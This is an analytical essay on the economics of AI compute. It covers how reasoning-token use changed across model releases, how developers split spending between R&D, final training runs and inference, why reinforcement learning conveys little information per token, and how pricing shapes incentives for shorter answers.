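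The independent tester micjm suspects that OpenAI cut the reasoning in its GPT-6.2 models to save money. *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) analysed a site where two models do the same real task and developers vote for the better result. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had reasoned about as much as their opponents, but both GPT-6.2 models reasoned far less, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Intelligence Index scores show that GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger than its predecessor, so cost-cutting can't be the only explanation. But if OpenAI also tuned the model to write less, it will look more token-efficient than better training alone made it.

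Some models have improved while using more tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported in February that Opus 4.6 used about 58 million output tokens to complete the index, twice as many as Opus 4.5. Without a test of Opus 4.5 using that many tokens, we can't tell how much of Opus 4.6's lead over it came from the extra output.

Figures from different months can also mislead, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 59 points at $1.04 per task. By September, the same model had 47 points on a newer version of the index, and *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put its cost at $1.99 per task. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 53 points with Sol's July score would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had got worse.

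### Why the record cannot isolate pre-training

The developers changed several things between almost any two of these models and disclosed few of them. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after only seven days, scored 4 points higher and used 10% to 30% more output tokens. A week is too short for a large pre-training run, so unless OpenAI had a second base model ready, the change came from post-training or settings. Outsiders could not have known this if the releases had been six months apart.

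*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study by the AI developer Nous Research, compared many models on questions that most of them could answer, which makes differences in length easier to interpret. Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. On one competition problem about apple trees, a version of DeepSeek's R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. In its shorter reasoning, gpt-oss-120b left out most words that a reader would want and rechecked its result much less. Post-training can teach these habits without requiring the model to do more in each forward pass.

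Nous Research also found that companies' successive closed models used fewer tokens, which it attributed to efforts to cut inference costs, while newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen used more. Both groups were improving their models, so whether token use rose or fell seems to have depended on what each developer wanted.

One result in the study does point to pre-training. Models used the fewest tokens on famous logic puzzles in their original form, which had appeared many times in their training data, and far more on altered versions. gpt-oss-120b answered the standard Monty Hall problem, with three doors and one prize, almost at once, but reasoned at length about a version with two prizes. Theory predicts this kind of recall, but it did not appear in mathematics, where two altered problems took almost the same number of tokens as the originals.

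Some of the tokens are also hard to count. OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of the reasoning and show users a summary, so testers have to rely on the billed token count. Some companies report reasoning tokens separately, but the study found those counts unreliable. Effort settings are hard to compare across releases because "max" can stand for a different amount of reasoning in each. If a new model uses a looped architecture, the compute per token can also change with no visible sign.

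GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, the best-measured saving between two successive OpenAI models. Length penalties in post-training have by themselves cut tokens by 44% to 76% with almost no loss of accuracy. GPT-5.5 also scored higher than GPT-5.4, which a length penalty alone would not explain, but reinforcement learning can raise scores too. Better pre-training may therefore have produced much of the saving or very little, and only OpenAI has the checkpoints to find out.

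## How AI developers divide their compute

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's training to measure how many test-time tokens better pre-training saves, but developers' compute use shows how they divide it. Under Erdil's rule, an efficient developer should use similar amounts of compute for training and for generating answers, unless the exchange rate between the two is extreme. Epoch AI's early estimate fitted this well, putting a year of OpenAI's answers at about 1.2 times the compute of one training run.

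The estimate assumed one training run a year and ignored differences between the models OpenAI served. If the average answer had come from a model a third the size of the newly trained one, a year of answers would have used 40% as much compute as the training run. The estimate also left out everything else a developer does with its chips, which turned out to use most of the compute.

### Final training runs are a small part of the bill

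Later estimates divide compute into research and development (R&D) and inference for customers, then separate out the final training run, which produces the released model.

| Use of compute | What it includes | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Pre-training and post-training of released models | Training, plus generating tokens for reinforcement learning |
| Other R&D | Experiments at various scales, synthetic data, models that the company never releases | Both |
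| Inference | Answers for users of the company's products | Generating tokens |

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share for three companies. They converted each model's training operations into dollars using a chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and an hourly rental price. At a quarter of the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip and $2 an hour, for example, the 5.9 × 10²³ operations of a Chinchilla-sized run would cost about $1.3 million. They then compared each company's total with its R&D compute spending. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock-market filings.

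| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend less on experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher training share of R&D spending fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training spending went to Hailuo 02, a video generator. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes experiments for Hailuo.

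The shares are of spending in dollars. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a job fails, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. Final runs would therefore have a larger share of operations than of spending.

### Testing the prediction

OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D had the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Half of the 2025 budget is a little over $8 billion, close to the $9 billion OpenAI had projected for R&D.

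Whether this confirms Erdil's prediction depends on what counts as training. If all R&D counts, the 2025 split was almost exactly even. If only final runs count, and they took a tenth of R&D, as in 2024, inference got ten times as much as training. That split would be best only at an exchange rate of 0.1, far below most measured rates.

Most R&D compute probably counts toward the training side of the trade-off, because experiments find better data and methods, which improve a model much as extra training compute would. Companies also have reasons to keep the final run small. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments. Applying its new post-training methods at a larger scale would have taken OpenAI more time, and it was under pressure from competitors.

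Fast growth complicates the comparison further, because a model's development comes before its use by customers. Suppose a developer uses equal amounts of compute to develop and to serve each model, and serving comes six months later on average. If its compute quadruples each year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it doubles in those six months. In any month, the developer then uses twice as much compute to develop the next model as to serve the current one, so R&D makes up two-thirds of that month's compute. By the same reasoning, an even split in each month would mean that each model eventually gets twice as much compute for serving as for development, which is the best split at an exchange rate of 0.5.

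Anthropic appears to spend about two-thirds of its compute budget on R&D. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The filing is the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic submitted on October 26 ahead of its initial public offering (IPO). Most of the compute spending went to R&D and less than an estimated third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers therefore cost less than about $3 billion, or 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

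Older figures also suggest that R&D took the larger share. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and $0.48 in the second quarter of 2026. Unless Anthropic was selling tokens below cost, at least 60% of its compute spending in early 2025 went to something other than serving paying customers.

Dollars are an unreliable measure of compute. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute spending rose to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue. About $5 billion of that was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, so the number of operations grew more slowly than spending. The research firm Sacra warns against inferring a profit margin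 from the ratio of revenue to compute spending, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

Anthropic gets more than 40% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell it computing power. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the company does not disclose how much it pays each cloud provider.

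### Reinforcement learning as a third use

Training compute can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer and then trains on it. Generating takes a quarter of the operations, but it uses chips less efficiently and can take most of the time. If chips reach 25% of their peak speed when training on answers and 5% when generating them, generation takes over 60% of the chip time.

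A model that reasons in fewer tokens needs less compute for reinforcement learning as well as for answering customers. If better pre-training halves the tokens per answer, the developer can run twice as many reinforcement learning attempts with the same compute. Erdil's calculation counts only the savings on customers' answers, so it would undervalue pre-training.

Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute for what the model learns, as Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict the next token to some extent, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn for most of the run. Chinchilla's loss of 1.93 corresponds to 2.8 bits. In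 reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before learning whether it succeeded, and success or failure carries at most one bit.

| Training | Tokens before the model gets feedback | Information per token, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, for most of the run | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | More than 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks of an hour or more | About 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

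The 10,000 figure comes from DeepSeek's R1, whose first version used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. The million is Ord's guess, based on the 16 million input and output tokens that METR allowed o3 for each task. A full bit also requires a success rate of 50%. At 90% the result carries about 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, so training a model to be highly reliable is even less efficient.

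Ord points out that these are upper limits, that graded rewards could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are worth more than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The success of reasoning models supports this last point. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at about the same loss, although its reinforcement learning could have supplied only a tiny fraction of the information that pre-training did.

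The low information per token in reinforcement learning also does not show that its returns shrink faster than those of pre-training. If reinforcement learning always takes 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same amount, its curve of performance against the logarithm of compute shifts sideways but keeps the same slope. The slope changes only if that ratio grows during training.

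Each step of reinforcement learning takes more compute if answers get longer. During R1's reinforcement learning, the average answer rose from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. When length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of steps, it then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if length stayed constant. Developers can avoid part of this loss by limiting answer length, and the length penalties that shorten answers for customers would also help.

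Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pre-training teaches a little about everything people have written about. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at the games they practised, but what they learned in one game usually did not help in another. He therefore expects gains to concentrate on the skills that developers choose to train. The programming benchmark on which Epoch AI found no acceleration weakly supports this view.

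Even if reinforcement learning has lower returns, developers may reasonably give it a large part of their training compute. Some skills, such as working for hours with software tools, are hard to learn from existing text, and developers may run short of new text for pre-training.

### Inference that improves the next model

Developers also use finished models to build new ones. In the essay published by Forethought, Ord describes how a model can use a great deal of inference to write and check proofs or programs, which the developer adds to the next model's pre-training text. The model can also assess existing documents so the developer can discard poor ones.

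Repeating the process could bring larger gains. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, with the same kind of self-play and tree search as the Hex programs. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, then started again with the improved network. Each round used compute on search to improve how well the network played without it. Language model developers could do the same by training a model on answers that an earlier model found through very long reasoning.

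Agents that write code and run experiments for the developer are another such use. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes telling the public how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates its compute. Under Epoch AI's definition, an agent's tokens count as R&D when it works for a researcher and as inference when it works for a customer, even if the same model does the same task.

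### What developers gain from shorter answers

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. Training a popular model therefore costs little per answer, but the developer has little time to spread that cost. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The 221-billion-parameter model in the opening example has to give about five billion long answers to make up for its extra training compute, or about 27 million a day for six months.

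A developer can replace a product without replacing its base model, as OpenAI's replacement of GPT-6 Sol after a week suggests, so it may have longer to recover the cost of pre-training than these figures imply. But developers commit very large sums before they know the demand. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion under its commitments, about half of it before the end of 2030, while its revenue is "primarily consumption-based", according to the amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

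How customers pay affects whether a developer wants short answers. Suppose generating a million tokens costs the developer $10, and it charges $30. A 10,000-token answer then earns 20 cents of profit, and an equally good 6,000-token answer earns 12 cents. If a customer instead pays $20 a month and asks 100 questions, the shorter answers raise the developer's monthly profit from $10 to $14. A developer that charges by the token loses revenue from shorter answers unless it raises its price, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

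Several things weaken the incentive to write more when customers pay by the token.

- Customers watch their bills. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because of what they were paying for tokens.
- A developer with too few chips can sell every token it generates. Shorter answers then let it serve more customers for the same revenue.
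- Some prices are below cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) describes the lowest prices on the market as less than what it costs to serve the tokens, so a developer charging them saves money with every token it cuts.

Companies respond to these incentives mainly by adjusting post-training and effort settings, which can change token use within weeks. Tokens per answer may therefore fall after a company changes how it charges, even if its base model stays the same.

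### Who gets the best performance

In the Forethought essay, Ord contrasts a world where AI improves mainly through training with one where users must pay for the gains each time they use it. When gains come from training, the developer pays a large cost once, and each extra user adds little to it. As with software, this favours low prices and a few large companies. Everyone got the same quality of help for about a dollar a day, which Ord compares to Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money buys a better Coca-Cola.

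When gains come from inference, users who pay more get better answers. Ord's example is OpenAI, which charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. As a rule of thumb, he treats increasing inference by one order of magnitude as equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 0.7 orders. Using 100 times as many tokens would then give about the same gain as 25 times the pre-training compute. If a developer got that gain from compute-optimal training instead, each token would take only about five times as much compute, and answers would not need to be longer.

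After training a model, a developer can normally use the same chips to run a vast number of copies at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the developer can run only 1% as many, so a new model has less immediate effect on the world. The first systems that match human workers might even cost more to run than the workers do. Stealing a model or downloading an open one would also be less useful, because the user would still have to pay for inference. Smaller companies might find it easier to compete.

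In 2026, the highest effort setting added only a few points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a general index, while AISI's largest token budgets let a model complete much longer hacking tasks. Users who can pay for more tokens therefore gain little on ordinary questions but a great deal on long, difficult ones.

Better pre-training does not give users equal access when it comes with a more expensive model, such as GPT-6 Astra. But the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score in November, so users who could not afford Astra waited only about two months for a model that scored as well.

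A developer can also train its next model on long answers from the current one. The developer pays to generate those answers once, and the next model's users get some of the benefit at ordinary answer lengths. Until that model is ready, the developer can use the longest and most expensive answers in its own research, at a scale few customers could afford.
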